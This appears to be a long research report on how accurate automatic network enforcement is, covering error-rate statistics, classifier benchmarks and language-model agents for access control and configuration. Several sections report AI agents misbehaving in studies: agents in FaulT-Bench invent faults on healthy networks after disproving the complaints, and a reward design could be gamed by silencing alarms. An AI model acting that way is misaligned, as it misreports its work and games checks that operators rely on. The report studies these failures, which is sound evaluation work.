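If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n trials without an error. This bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. Drug-safety specialists still use it for side effects that no trial has recorded, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

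To show 99% precision, meaning that fewer than 1% of its blocks are wrong, a model must make about 300 blocks without an error. To show a false positive rate of 1 in 10 million, it must process about 30 million legitimate flows without blocking any. Either test would take about three days on the example network.

If the model made one mistake during the test, it would need around 470 blocks instead of 300, because the upper bound on its error rate would be about 4.7 divided by the number of blocks. Measuring an error rate takes more data than showing that it lies below a limit. Measuring a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 blocks, according to the standard formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026).

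When attacks are rare, a short test with no false positives is weak evidence that a model's alerts will usually be correct. *The First Positive*, an article on medical testing, considers a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test's false positive rate is 1 in 13,000 rather than zero, its precision (the share of positive results that are correct) drops from 100% to 4.9%. Even after 13,000 results without a false positive, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 4,300 by the 3/n rule, which gives an approximate 95% upper limit when an event hasn't occurred in n trials. At that rate, precision would be below 2%.

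Real attacks are much scarcer than legitimate flows. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied had 11 successful attacks in about four years, so at that rate it would need more than a century to collect 300. A vendor can pool blocks from many customers, and Microsoft says it measures Defender's precision on production data. Pooling provides enough cases, but an average of 99% across all customers could hide one customer whose unusual software causes most of the mistakes.

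Someone also has to establish the right answer for each trial. Analysts can count wrong blocks by checking only the flows that the model flagged, but to count missed attacks they would have to search everything it let through. At the supercomputing centre, investigating a known attack took 53 days on average, and network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 attacks. Labelling errors limit the test too, because a test set with one wrong label in 10,000 can't demonstrate an error rate of 1 in 10 million. Researchers have documented systematic labelling errors in the original version of Santillana's benchmark.

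Engineers of safety-critical software have long faced this problem. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond what anyone can achieve or demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes a table of how many demands a system must handle without failure to support a given reliability claim, and it acknowledges that testing can hardly establish the highest levels.

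Traffic filtering is comparatively easy to test because it provides millions of trials every day. Drastic actions need the most evidence, but they tend to happen too rarely to provide much. For example, a system might cut off a whole data centre at most twice a year, so collecting 300 such blocks would take at least 150 years.

### Replay, shadow mode and simulated networks

The quickest way to get many trials is replay, in which engineers feed recorded traffic through the model and compare its decisions with the known answers. They can run months of traffic in hours, give two versions of the model the same input, and repeat a case to see whether the answer changes.

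Replay can overstate a model's accuracy if engineers choose the test data carelessly. With Santillana's random split, the model ranked a random attack above a random legitimate flow more than 99.9% of the time. That figure fell to about 73% when the model was tested on traffic from a later day. The later day is the fairer test because a deployed model always works on traffic that arrives after its training.

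Some recordings also leave out information that detectors use. Santillana first rebuilt the week's traffic from flow summaries, which don't include packet contents. On this rebuilt traffic, the conventional detector, with more than 50,000 rules, caught only about 0.1% of the attacks. On the original recordings, it caught between 0.2% and 2.2%, depending on the day. Both results were poor, but rebuilt traffic could have made a much better detector look poor too.

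Recorded traffic doesn't change when a model blocks part of it. If the model stops a flow at 10:02, the rest of the recording still shows what happened when nobody stopped it. On a live network, a user might have retried six times or called the help desk, and an attacker might have switched to another address.

Shadow mode avoids stale data because the model runs on current traffic, devices and software. It is the best of these tests for estimating how often a model would wrongly block people on a particular network. But users don't complain about blocks that never happened, so analysts have to find mistakes by checking the recorded decisions. Real attacks also arrive slowly, so it can take a long time to measure how many the model catches.

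Shadow mode can also miss feedback. If the system enforces no denials during the test, the recent-denials term in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' formula stays at zero, so engineers won't see one mistaken denial lead to another. Shadow mode doesn't test the last step either, in which the enforcement point receives an instruction and carries it out.

Engineers can test a model on a simulated copy of the network, where they can launch thousands of attacks and isolate a core router without hurting anyone. A network digital twin is a more elaborate copy that engineers keep up to date with data from the real network. Belter and Głąbowski (2026) note in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* that a twin can predict what an action is likely to do, but can't by itself settle whether the system should allow that action under present conditions. Keeping the twin synchronised is also difficult, and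 if it lacks a server added last night, it can't predict what happens when the model cuts that server off.

Simulations are weakest at measuring false positives, because legitimate traffic contains many oddities that nobody thought to simulate. Axelsson suspected this flaw in a large US military-funded evaluation of the late 1990s. When its organisers used new attacks in the final test, detection rates fell sharply, but false alarms did not rise to match. Axelsson thought this was because the background traffic had not changed between training and test, so the detectors never encountered unfamiliar but harmless behaviour. The evaluation data were not available to check this.

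The three methods work best together. Operators can use replay to reject a bad model in an afternoon, a simulated network to see what its blocks would break, and shadow mode to estimate how much legitimate live traffic it would block. None of these methods shows how users and attackers respond to real blocks, so operators usually begin enforcement on a small part of the network.

### Trials that are not independent

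The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions the model will face later. Network events are rarely independent, because many have the same cause. In one break-in at the supercomputing centre, a compromised server set off more than 1,000 alerts, nearly all for the same kind of login attempt. A model that handled all of them correctly would have passed closer to one independent trial than to 1,000.

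Statisticians have a standard adjustment for clustered data. If events come in groups of m and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, n events count as about n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) independent ones. For example, 300 faultless blocks in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 55 independent blocks, which raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to 5.5%.

Shared causes also affect how much an error rate disrupts users. A false positive rate of 1 in 10 million gives the example network about 365 wrong blocks a year. A help desk can handle one a day. But if a software update makes every laptop contact an unfamiliar server, they could all come in one morning, and the office would stop working. One faulty input can do the same on a much larger scale, as Cloudflare's feature file did in November 2025, and a test that ended the day before would have found nothing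 wrong.

The bound also holds only while conditions resemble those in the test. Traffic patterns drift, attacks vary with the seasons and training data go out of date, so a bound from March may not hold in September. Belter and Głąbowski point out that an automatic action that was acceptable when evaluated can also become unsafe after other changes to the network. Operators therefore need to keep sampling and checking decisions after the model starts to act.

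Retraining corrects for some drift, but it produces a different model to which the old test results no longer strictly apply. On the example network, showing a false positive rate of 1 in 10 million takes three days of traffic without a false positive. An operator who retrained the model every night would replace each version before its test was a third complete. A company with Cloudflare's traffic could collect 30 million requests very quickly, but they would all come from the same short period, so a model that passed on a Tuesday afternoon would still be untested on weekend traffic.

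## How accurate are the classifiers and risk scores that trigger blocks?

Published accuracy scores for traffic classifiers are mostly above 95% and often above 99%. The scores fall, sometimes so far that the classifier is useless, when researchers prevent flows from the same attack from appearing in both the training and test data, or test the model on another network. There is less evidence from live systems, and much of it comes from vendors.

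### A laboratory test with 30 samples

Amaral and colleagues, whose software blocked a flood in 21 seconds, describe their classifier as "accurate enough to be trusted without supervision". They trained it on traffic that included seven kinds of denial-of-service attack and nine kinds of scan, but tested it on only 30 samples, 15 attacks and 15 normal. It caught every attack and wrongly flagged one normal sample, for an accuracy of 96.7%, a precision of 93.8% and a recall of 100%.

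One mistake in 15 is a false positive rate of 6.7%. On the previous section's example network, where 100 of 10 million daily flows are malicious, that rate would cause about 667,000 wrong blocks a day, and only about one block in 6,700 would be correct. Reaching 99% precision would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 10 million. The classifier judges groups of flows, so it would make fewer decisions, but its precision would be just as low if malicious groups were equally rare.

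The test is also too small to estimate the error rate precisely. With one error in 15, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 32%. Even the low end would mean about 17,000 wrong blocks a day on the example network.

In the live demonstration, the system correctly blocked one flood. The flood was easy to distinguish from ordinary use because it sent 639 packets a second from more than 7,500 source ports. Amaral and colleagues don't report how much legitimate traffic the system judged during the run. They showed that the automation works from detection to block, but they provide far too little evidence to justify leaving it unsupervised.

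### Why benchmark scores run high

*From Detection to Response* (2026) used larger tests and reports 99.84% accuracy on one public benchmark and 95.30% on another. It describes a false positive rate below 5% as low enough to spare a security team from alert fatigue, but a 5% rate would produce 500,000 false alarms a day on the example network.

These benchmarks are recordings of traffic, usually from a laboratory, with a label on every flow. Researchers commonly shuffle the flows, train a model on 70% of them and test it on the rest. But a single attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, so shuffling puts some in the training set and others in the test set. The model can then score well by recognising near-copies of flows it was trained on.

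In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) reproduced the near-perfect published scores on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used benchmark, then repeated the test with whole attack campaigns held out of training. For each test, the table shows the model with the best F1 for classifying whether a flow is an attack. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect.

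| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 data, shuffled flows | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.997 |
| 2017 data, whole campaigns held out | 80.1% | 47.4% | 0.596 |
| Corrected 2017 data, whole campaigns held out | 98.9% | 91.2% | 0.949 |
| Trained on 2017 data, tested on 2018 data | 89.7% | 68.3% | 0.776 |
| Trained on 2018 data, tested on 2017 data | 53.8% | 40.1% | 0.459 |

In Campos's test, which held out whole attack campaigns from the training data, the best model missed more than half of the attack flows. The test is deliberately strict, because some of the held-out attacks used tools that were missing from the training data. Real attackers also change tools, so this result is probably closer to what an operator would get than the result of an easier test.

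Faulty labels explain much of the drop. Other researchers had reprocessed the raw 2017 traffic to fix errors in how software divided it into flows, and had corrected the labels. F1 recovered to 0.949 on that version. Campos kept only the successful attacks in the corrected data, which may have made the task easier, since failed attempts are harder to classify. The result is still the most encouraging in the table, but its false positive rate works out to about 0.3%, which would mean roughly 30,000 wrong blocks a day on the example network.

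Some features also reveal attacks only because of how the test data was made. In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants malicious code in a web page, and detectors normally look for it in the page's contents. The 2018 benchmark's flow records don't include those contents, yet a model identified the attack surprisingly often. Campos suspects it had learned some quirk of the laboratory's attack software, such as packet timing. A model like that would probably miss the same attack from a different tool.

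Campos also tried specialised models, each trained to detect one type of attack, and suggested pairing each with its own response. For instance, a detector for distributed floods might trigger dropped connections. On the 2018 data, that detector caught 68.4% of the flood traffic, but about half of the flows it flagged were something else (50.3% precision). More than a quarter of the flows in that dataset were floods, so precision would be much lower on a network where floods are rare.

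In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson warned that network traffic is highly varied, that mistakes in intrusion detection have unusually serious consequences and that sound evaluation is difficult. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in each. They looked for pitfalls such as inaccurate labels, misleading features and tests confined to the laboratory.

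### Tests on another network

The last two rows of Campos's table come from models trained on one laboratory network and tested on another, with largely the same attack tools. Results depended heavily on which network supplied the training data. A model trained on the 2017 data had an F1 of 0.776 on the 2018 data. That is slightly above the 0.767 of the best model trained on the 2018 data and tested on held-out campaigns from that data, so changing networks did not lower the score further. The best model trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data had an F1 of only 0.459, and nearly half of the flows it flagged were legitimate.

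Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, found a much steeper drop on industrial networks of sensors and controllers. They trained four small models on one dataset, where all four reached an F1 of about 0.97. They then tested the models, without retraining, on two other networks with realistic proportions of attacks, and F1 fell to 0.18–0.28 on one and 0.09–0.13 on the other.

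On the second network, a decision tree caught 97.6% of the attacks, but its accuracy was only 7.8%, which means it also flagged about 99% of the legitimate traffic. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have shut down nearly all communication in the plant.

Port numbers, which indicate the service a connection uses, were the main cause. Earlier researchers had shown that a model could do well on a popular benchmark using only the destination port. Hakim and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing exact port numbers with four broad categories, but the models then relied on the categories. The decision tree's most influential sign of an attack was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of the attack traffic in training but only 0.42% and 0.09% on the other two networks.

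The models in this comparison could use only 16 simple features because the three datasets recorded different things, and one network lacked four of those features. A commercial product with richer data might transfer better. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) was similarly limited, with only seven features common to its two datasets. Its best model within a single dataset, a random forest, did much worse when trained on either dataset and tested on the other, and in one test a naive Bayes model caught only 5.41% of attacks.

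Hakim and colleagues also made the test sets more balanced between attacks and normal traffic, as many researchers do. The same decision tree's F1 on the second industrial network then rose from 0.134 to 0.530. A buyer comparing two products' F1 scores therefore needs to know the proportion of attacks in each test.

Training on local data can help, but not reliably. With 14,805 labelled samples from the first of the new networks, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. Another model reached 0.585 with 2,961 samples but got worse with more. A third didn't improve. An operator would have to collect labelled attacks from its own network and still might not get a usable model.

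### What Defender's 99% precision covers

Microsoft reports a precision of at least 99% for Defender. If that is accurate, at most about one containment in 100 hits a device or account that no attacker controls. The figure comes from real customers' networks, so it already reflects how rare attacks are and needs no correction for the base rate. It is also more plausible than a similar claim about single network flows would be, because Defender acts on incidents that combine several alerts, which filters out most harmless events before the containment step.

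The number of people affected depends on how many containments Defender makes as well as on its error rate. If one containment in 100 is wrong, Defender makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 containments and 10,000 in a million. Microsoft's description doesn't include the number of containments or separate figures for different actions.

It also doesn't give recall, the share of attacks that are detected. A system can reach 99% precision by acting only on the most blatant attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* illustrates the trade-off between catching attacks and limiting false positives in a simulated company. Fixed signatures found 73% of the attack cases but produced 4,640 false positives a day. With a limit of 10 false positives a day, signatures found none, models of each user's normal behaviour found 7%, and the best method, which combined many risk signals and gave more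 weight to rare ones, found 49%. The simulation included roughly as many harmless look-alikes as attacks, so the percentages won't carry over to Defender, but the trade-off applies to any detector.

Microsoft says it judges whether a containment was correct by combining machine-learning outputs, correlation across its products and expert-led review of incidents. Models therefore help to check other models' decisions, and a mistake that both miss would be counted as a correct containment. Microsoft doesn't state what share of cases experts review, or how it counts a case when the customer disagrees.

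*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports customers' verdicts on another Microsoft product, a threat-detection agent that raises alerts. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. This share was lowest, at 72.9%, for alerts about the earliest stage of an attack, when the only evidence may be an unusual login that could equally be harmless. The customers chose which alerts to grade, so the sample may not be typical.

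An alert only takes up an analyst's time, so Microsoft can raise one on weaker evidence than it would need for containment. The gap between 80% and 99% therefore doesn't discredit the containment figure. But the agent's results show how hard it is to be precise early in an attack, when containment would do the most good.

### Risk scores for logins

In many organisations, a risk score determines whether a login is blocked or requires a second factor or a password change. Microsoft's identity service calculates one score during the login and another afterwards, when it has more data. If the customer has set up the relevant policy, a user whom the service rates as risky after a login must reset their password before logging in again.

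Public accuracy figures for these scores are scarce and hard to interpret. Simons (2021), in *Announcing Improved Identity Protection Signal Quality and Visibility*, introduced a new version of the model that scores logins after they happen. The new version cut the number of logins flagged as low-risk by more than 60%, and its precision "improved by 100%", but the announcement does not give the precision before or after the change.

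If "improved by 100%" means that precision doubled, it was at most 50% before, so at least half of the old low-risk flags were wrong. The new model also flagged fewer than 40 logins as low-risk for every 100 that the old one did. Even with doubled precision, those flags included less than 80% as many real compromises as before, assuming that attacks were equally common. At least a fifth of the compromised logins therefore left the low-risk category, either because they moved to a higher risk level or because the model stopped flagging them.

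These figures are five years old and cover only the lowest risk level, which few organisations would use as grounds for a block. They don't show how accurate the current scores are.

Customers can't easily measure the error rate from the service's own records. Microsoft's system dismisses a risk and records "AI confirmed sign-in safe" both when it classifies the flag as a false positive and when the user has cleared the risk by passing a second login check or changing the password. A count of these labels therefore includes both wrong flags and risks that the policy dealt with, some of which may have been real attacks.

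### False alerts in working security teams

Security teams have long complained about false alerts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners for *99% False Positives* (2022) and then did a broader study with 21. Practitioners confirmed that their tools raised many false alarms, but attributed most of them to benign triggers, which are correct detections of legitimate activity. The study collected opinions, so the 99% in its title isn't a measured error rate.

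Benign triggers are a serious problem for automatic blocking because more accurate detection doesn't remove them. A detector may correctly identify a machine that is scanning the network, but it also needs information about whether the company hired someone to do the scanning.

Yang and colleagues studied a supercomputing centre whose system automatically blocked addresses matching "high-confidence" patterns. The system used rules rather than a learned model, and its designers meant it to be conservative. Between December 2020 and July 2022, it handled 6.47 million alerts without an analyst. About 2.53 million of them, or 39%, were benign triggers.

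That doesn't mean the centre cut off 2.5 million legitimate users, because one address can set off thousands of alerts. Security firms the centre had hired to test its defences were also a major source of benign triggers. The address with the most days of blocked activity, 573, belonged to a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system and never documented. Blocking a tester does much less harm than blocking a researcher in the middle of an experiment.

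The true share of mistakes could also be higher than 39%, because Yang and colleagues counted a blocked alert as a mistake only if they could confirm that its trigger was benign. They counted the rest as attempted attacks, so a legitimate connection that nobody recognised would have counted as a correct block. Even with help from staff who knew the network, they couldn't explain 24% of all the alerts from that period.

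Few organisations publish data like this. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, still relies on measurements from a single operational environment for the share of alerts that come from real attacks.

### Accuracy after a month

*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) measured how drift, meaning changes in traffic or behaviour after training, affects a classifier. It used traffic recorded in early 2026 from a large company with millions of users. The classifier was trained on an earlier month, then tested on traffic from that month and from later.

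| | Earlier month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 5.0% | 10.9% |
| Legitimate flows wrongly flagged | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The share of missed attacks more than doubled, while the false positive rate halved. An operator who judged the model by users' complaints would have thought it was improving. The labels came from the company's existing security system and were then checked by experts. Attacks that system missed may therefore have been labeled as normal traffic, in which case the real share of missed attacks was higher in both months.

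Only 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows, about 3%, had shifted noticeably from one month to the next, so a fairly small change in the traffic came with a large loss of recall. Larger changes can be much worse. In one test on the 2017 benchmark, where the later data contained new types of attack, the share of attacks missed rose from almost zero to 60% and the false positive rate from 1.4% to 20.6%. That test simulated drift by dividing the data according to its content, so it doesn't show how long such a decline would take on a live network.

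Retraining restored the model's performance on the company's later traffic, where the updated version missed only 1.9% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.8% of legitimate flows. But when retested on the earlier month, it wrongly flagged about 20% of legitimate flows, up from 3.3% before the update, because retraining had partly erased what it had learned about normal traffic from that period. A model retrained during a business's quiet month could therefore block regular customers when the busy season returns.

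## How reliable are language-model agents that decide access or write network policy?

Unlike a traffic classifier, a language-model agent can read a written policy, look up facts with software tools and explain its answer in sentences. Researchers have tried using such agents to judge every access request directly, and to write rules that ordinary software, such as a firewall, enforces. Having the agent write rules leaves time to check its work before it affects anyone, but a bad rule applies to every request that matches it.

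### Judging each request

In Agentic-ZTA, where nine agents make up the policy decision point, each agent that assesses a request returns a verdict, a trust score s and a confidence c, both between 0 and 1. If no core agent denies the request, ordinary code combines the core and supporting agents' scores:

T = sum of (c × s) / sum of c

A request with T = 0.80 would pass in a low-sensitivity zone, where the threshold is 0.70, but fail in a high-sensitivity zone, where the threshold is 0.85. If no core agent responds, the system denies the request.

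The formula is predictable, but its inputs come from a language model that rates its own confidence. Roy and colleagues don't test whether agents that report high confidence are right more often.

A core agent's denial stands regardless of its confidence. In one test case, a drone presented a certificate that was already active in another session, a sign of cloning. According to the table of results, the certificate agent found the certificate valid and allowed the request with a confidence of 0.85. The identity agent detected the second session and denied the request with a confidence of 0.60, and the denial rightly stood. The system also revoked the certificate and quarantined the session, so a wrong denial can disrupt a device's access well beyond one request.

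Roy and colleagues ran the system on a simulated military network shared by several nations. All the agents used one model, Llama 3.1, with different instructions, tools and policies for each. They tested it on 160 artificial requests, half of them legitimate. Accuracy was 95.0%, precision 93.9% and recall 96.3%, with a denial counted as a positive result.

| | Agents deny | Agents allow |
|---|---|---|
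| Illegitimate request (80) | 77 | 3 |
| Legitimate request (80) | 5 | 75 |

The paper's version of this table swaps the 77 and the 75, which doesn't fit the even split or the stated rates. In both versions, the agents wrongly allowed three requests and wrongly denied five.

With only 160 cases, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 90% to 97%. The share of illegitimate requests that get through is even less certain. Three of 80 did (3.75%), with an interval from about 1% to 10%. If 1% of requests were illegitimate instead of 50%, the same error rates would make only about 13% of denials correct.

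For comparison, Roy and colleagues wrote the same policies as if-then rules, which got all 160 requests right. The test suits rules because each artificial request lists the deciding facts in separate fields, such as a failed second login factor or an outdated patch. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes, but it could at best match the rules on this test.

The rules took 0.7 milliseconds per request. The agents took about 46 seconds when a core agent denied the drone's request, and 134 seconds when both groups of agents had to answer. Roy and colleagues measured these times on ordinary processors and didn't test graphics processors, which would probably be much faster. Under load, the system handled about one request every two minutes. It is meant to recheck open sessions every ten minutes, so rechecking five or six sessions would use up its capacity.

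Roy and colleagues think the main benefit of agents is that they can make decisions autonomously, without rules written by an administrator. They also expect clearer explanations, better handling of new threats and faster policy changes, but they don't claim that agents are more accurate than rules.

The evidence for these benefits is thin. The policies that the agents retrieved in the cloned-certificate case were already structured rules with conditions and priorities, so somebody still had to write them. Editing a stored policy changed the agents' decisions without retraining, but if-then rules can also be edited without retraining. The test set had no separate group of threats that the policies didn't cover, and Roy and colleagues didn't test whether text planted in a request or a log could sway the agents. Explanations are the most believable advantage, since an operator learns more from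 a sentence about a second active session than from a rule number, but nobody has yet measured how often those explanations are correct.

### Writing rules for other software to enforce

In intent-based networking, an operator states a goal in plain language, such as letting the engineering team reach a file server during office hours. Software turns the goal into a structured policy, checks it against existing policies and configures the network. A language model can translate the goal into a policy, but checking that policy against the others is harder.

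In *NetInspector*, Zhang, Hu and Gu (2026) first tested language models on this check without any special support. The models missed between 32% and 58% of the violations, depending on the model and how the researchers prompted or trained it. A random forest, a much older technique, missed 6% in the same comparison.

The researchers examined the failures by hand and concluded that the models failed mainly because they lacked facts about the network. For example, a standing policy might block the student dormitories from a service, while a new one allows a particular computer to use it. A model can recognize the conflict only if it knows that the computer is in a dormitory.

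NetInspector requires the model to look up facts about the network before a draft is accepted. The model has six tools for querying a live record of the network's layout, group memberships, access rules and bandwidth limits. It can use them, for example, to list a group's members, find the path between two machines or check whether two time windows overlap. The model first compares the wording of the two policies, then looks up any missing information. The software accepts a verdict of "conflict" or "safe" only after the model has retrieved at least one fact.

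Zhang and colleagues report that NetInspector missed about 3% of violations on a benchmark of 2,224 artificial cases, while three earlier methods missed 35% to 48%. One of those methods uses the random forest that had done well before. Its performance fell sharply when the mix of network services changed, while NetInspector's held up.

The 3% figure depends heavily on the underlying model. Zhang and colleagues report the errors of five models on the benchmark, which contains 437 violations. They also tested a simpler design that put the raw network data into the prompt and gave the model no tools.

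| Model | Missed violations, raw data | Missed violations, NetInspector | False alarms, raw data | False alarms, NetInspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 19 | 144 | 29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49 | 53 | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87 | 66 | 72 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 84 | 135 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 105 | 116 | 154 | 83 |

The best model missed 19 of 437 violations (4.3%), and the other four missed 12% to 27%. The tools helped mainly by reducing false alarms. Three of the five models missed slightly more violations with the tools than with the raw data. All five are small or inexpensive, so a stronger model might do better.

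Checking a draft against 100 standing policies took between 22 and 107 seconds, which is acceptable for a rule that may stay in place for months. To save time, a filter first discards every standing policy that has no named user, group or machine in common with the draft. This cuts model calls by about 90%, but it looks risky because two policies may conflict without sharing a name. One might cover "dorms" and the other a single computer there, or they might cover separate flows that cross the same link. Unless the software expands the names first, the filter could miss the conflicts that are hardest to spot. Zhang and colleagues report how much work the filter saves, but not whether it misses any violations.

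NetInspector also compares policies only in pairs, so it can miss conflicts among three or more. For example, any two of three bandwidth reservations could fit on a link even though all three together exceed its capacity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and expect NetInspector to miss more violations on real networks than on their benchmark.

### Training on the results of deployed defences

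An agent can also learn from what its rules do once they are running. In *Advancing LLM-Based Security Automation with Customized Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2025) built SecLoop, a system for telecom networks meant to run without human intervention. A fairly small language model reads a summary of security alerts and writes a defence, which is a list of security tools to run and their settings. The defence might block an address or change a firewall rule.

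In training, the model writes seven candidate defences for the same alerts. SecLoop deploys each one on its own pair of virtual machines, where one machine attacks the other. A reinforcement-learning method called SA-GRPO then scores the results and compares each candidate with the group:

advantage = candidate's reward − average reward of the group

Training makes the model more likely to write defences with a positive advantage and less likely to write the rest. Testing the defences on virtual machines shows which ones worked, so experts don't have to label the right answer for each attack.

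The reward gives a defence credit for having the right format, running without errors and stopping the attack, and a second language model penalises it for being too harsh. The penalty matters because cutting everything off is an easy way to stop an attack. When Cao and colleagues removed the penalty, accuracy fell by an average of 10.0%. The largest fall, 26.9%, came from removing the rewards for running without errors and for stopping the attack.

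The reward for stopping an attack gives a defence full marks if no alarms follow it, so the model could in principle earn them by switching off the alarm. Cao and colleagues don't report that this happened, and their final test was stricter, counting a defence as correct only if it ran, stopped the attack and left the defended system undisturbed. The model scored 92.7% on that test in simulation and 91.4% on small edge computers, where an answer took 48 seconds instead of 0.74.

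About one defence in 14 therefore failed in simulation. Cao and colleagues don't report how many of these failures let the attack through and how many broke a working service, which an operator would need to know. The tests also replayed real attack methods, so the score doesn't cover what the model does after a false alert. The general-purpose GPT-4.1, without this training, scored only 1.2% lower on average. The training brought a small model up to the level of a much larger one, which helps companies that want to run it on their own equipment, but it didn't make the model reliable enough to leave unsupervised.

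### Diagnosing and repairing networks

Before an agent can safely change a faulty network, it has to work out what is wrong. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 126 diagnosis tasks based on real telecom maintenance cases. The agent sends commands, receives recorded replies from network devices, and has to name the faulty device, the component and the cause. The best combination of agent and model, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, got 47.6% of the tasks right. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 got 34.9%. Human experts got 81%, but needed 40 to 60 minutes per task.

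Codex was less accurate when the equipment was more varied, scoring 67% on tasks with few vendors and device types and 39% on the rest. OpenAI has since released a newer model than GPT-5.5, so the gap to the experts may have narrowed.

The tasks in CTBench always contain a fault. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) also includes healthy networks with complaints about faults that don't exist. Its three agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, scored an average of 0.93 out of 1 when a complaint was accurate, but on healthy networks they reported a fault in 11% to 24% of the runs they finished. The logs show that they usually disproved the complaint, then kept searching until they found a harmless condition to blame.

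Vague complaints made this worse. When Tseng and colleagues rewrote the complaints in the voice of an unsure novice, the agents blamed a healthy network in 31% of finished runs. In another version without addresses or device names, the figure was 47%. The agents in this benchmark only gave a diagnosis, but an agent with permission to act on it might have reconfigured a working network.

Repairs can break things too. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, gave agents 231 faulty configurations, some from networks with hundreds of routers. They scored each repair by the network's requirements, such as one router being able to reach another:

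fix score = restored / (restored + still broken + newly broken)

GPT-5 mini had a fix score of 45%, and newly broken requirements made up 4.4% of the same total. Asadli and colleagues then let it consult a verifier, a program that calculates, without touching the live network, how a configuration would forward traffic. Newly broken requirements fell to 1.3%, but the fix score also fell, to 41%. They suggest that the feedback made the model more cautious. For an agent that acts alone, breaking fewer requirements is probably worth the lower fix score, because people at least already know about the faults it leaves in place.

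Larger models have struggled with configuration as well. In *NetAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5 completed only 24% of its 75 runs.

### Getting the same answer twice

Most of these scores describe a single attempt at each task, while an enforcement system may face the same kind of request thousands of times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models repeatedly on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model answered every variant correctly on all four tries, 16 answers in all, the five models' average fell to 86%.

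Models that score similarly on a single try can differ much more in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, which tests consistency.

If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, only about 61% of families would have all 16 answers right. The real figure is much higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues found that, averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Testers can find the questions a model always gets wrong and write a rule to handle them, but a model may answer one of the other questions correctly in every test and then get it wrong in use.

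The test's results don't transfer directly to access decisions because 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But even on the text-only families, the top nine models scored only 83% to 97% on the stricter measure.

Agents doing network tasks vary more from one attempt to the next. *Can AI Agents Detect and Repair Artifact Drift in Network Experiments?* (2026) had agents repeatedly attempt tasks that involved repairing inconsistent records of network experiments. In 27.7% of the combinations of agent setup and task, some attempts passed and others failed. The smallest model used with one of the agents passed 59.6% of tasks on its first attempt but only 45.4% over five, so a buyer who ran a single trial would have overestimated it.

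A model can also be consistently wrong. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two OpenAI models judged whether files of evidence showed that a network task was complete. They accepted all six clean files and all 24 that the researchers had altered. They gave the same verdicts on every repeat, so taking a majority vote would not have corrected the errors. A rule-based checker accepted the six clean files and rejected the 24 altered ones.

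Roy and colleagues tried to make Agentic-ZTA repeatable by having the model always choose its most probable next word, but they didn't measure repeatability across their test set. The nearest evidence is their load test, in which the system allowed all 85 copies of one legitimate request. By the 3/n rule, that puts the chance of wrongly denying this request below about 3.5%, but the request was easy, so the result is weak evidence about borderline ones.

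The gap matters because sessions are rechecked every ten minutes, or 48 times in an eight-hour day. The agents wrongly denied 6.25% of legitimate requests in the test. If those errors depend only on the content of the request, about 6% of legitimate sessions would fail at the start and the rest would run all day. If each recheck has an independent 6.25% chance of a wrong denial, about 95% of legitimate sessions would be cut off at least once during the day.

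## What has happened when automatic enforcement was wrong?

Most well-documented failures of 2025 and 2026 come from large providers that had to explain them to customers. The providers described four kinds of fault. A model can misclassify a legitimate message or user even when the rest of the system works. A decision can be based on false information. The software that runs the model or carries out its decisions can break. An agent with permission to make changes can choose a destructive one.

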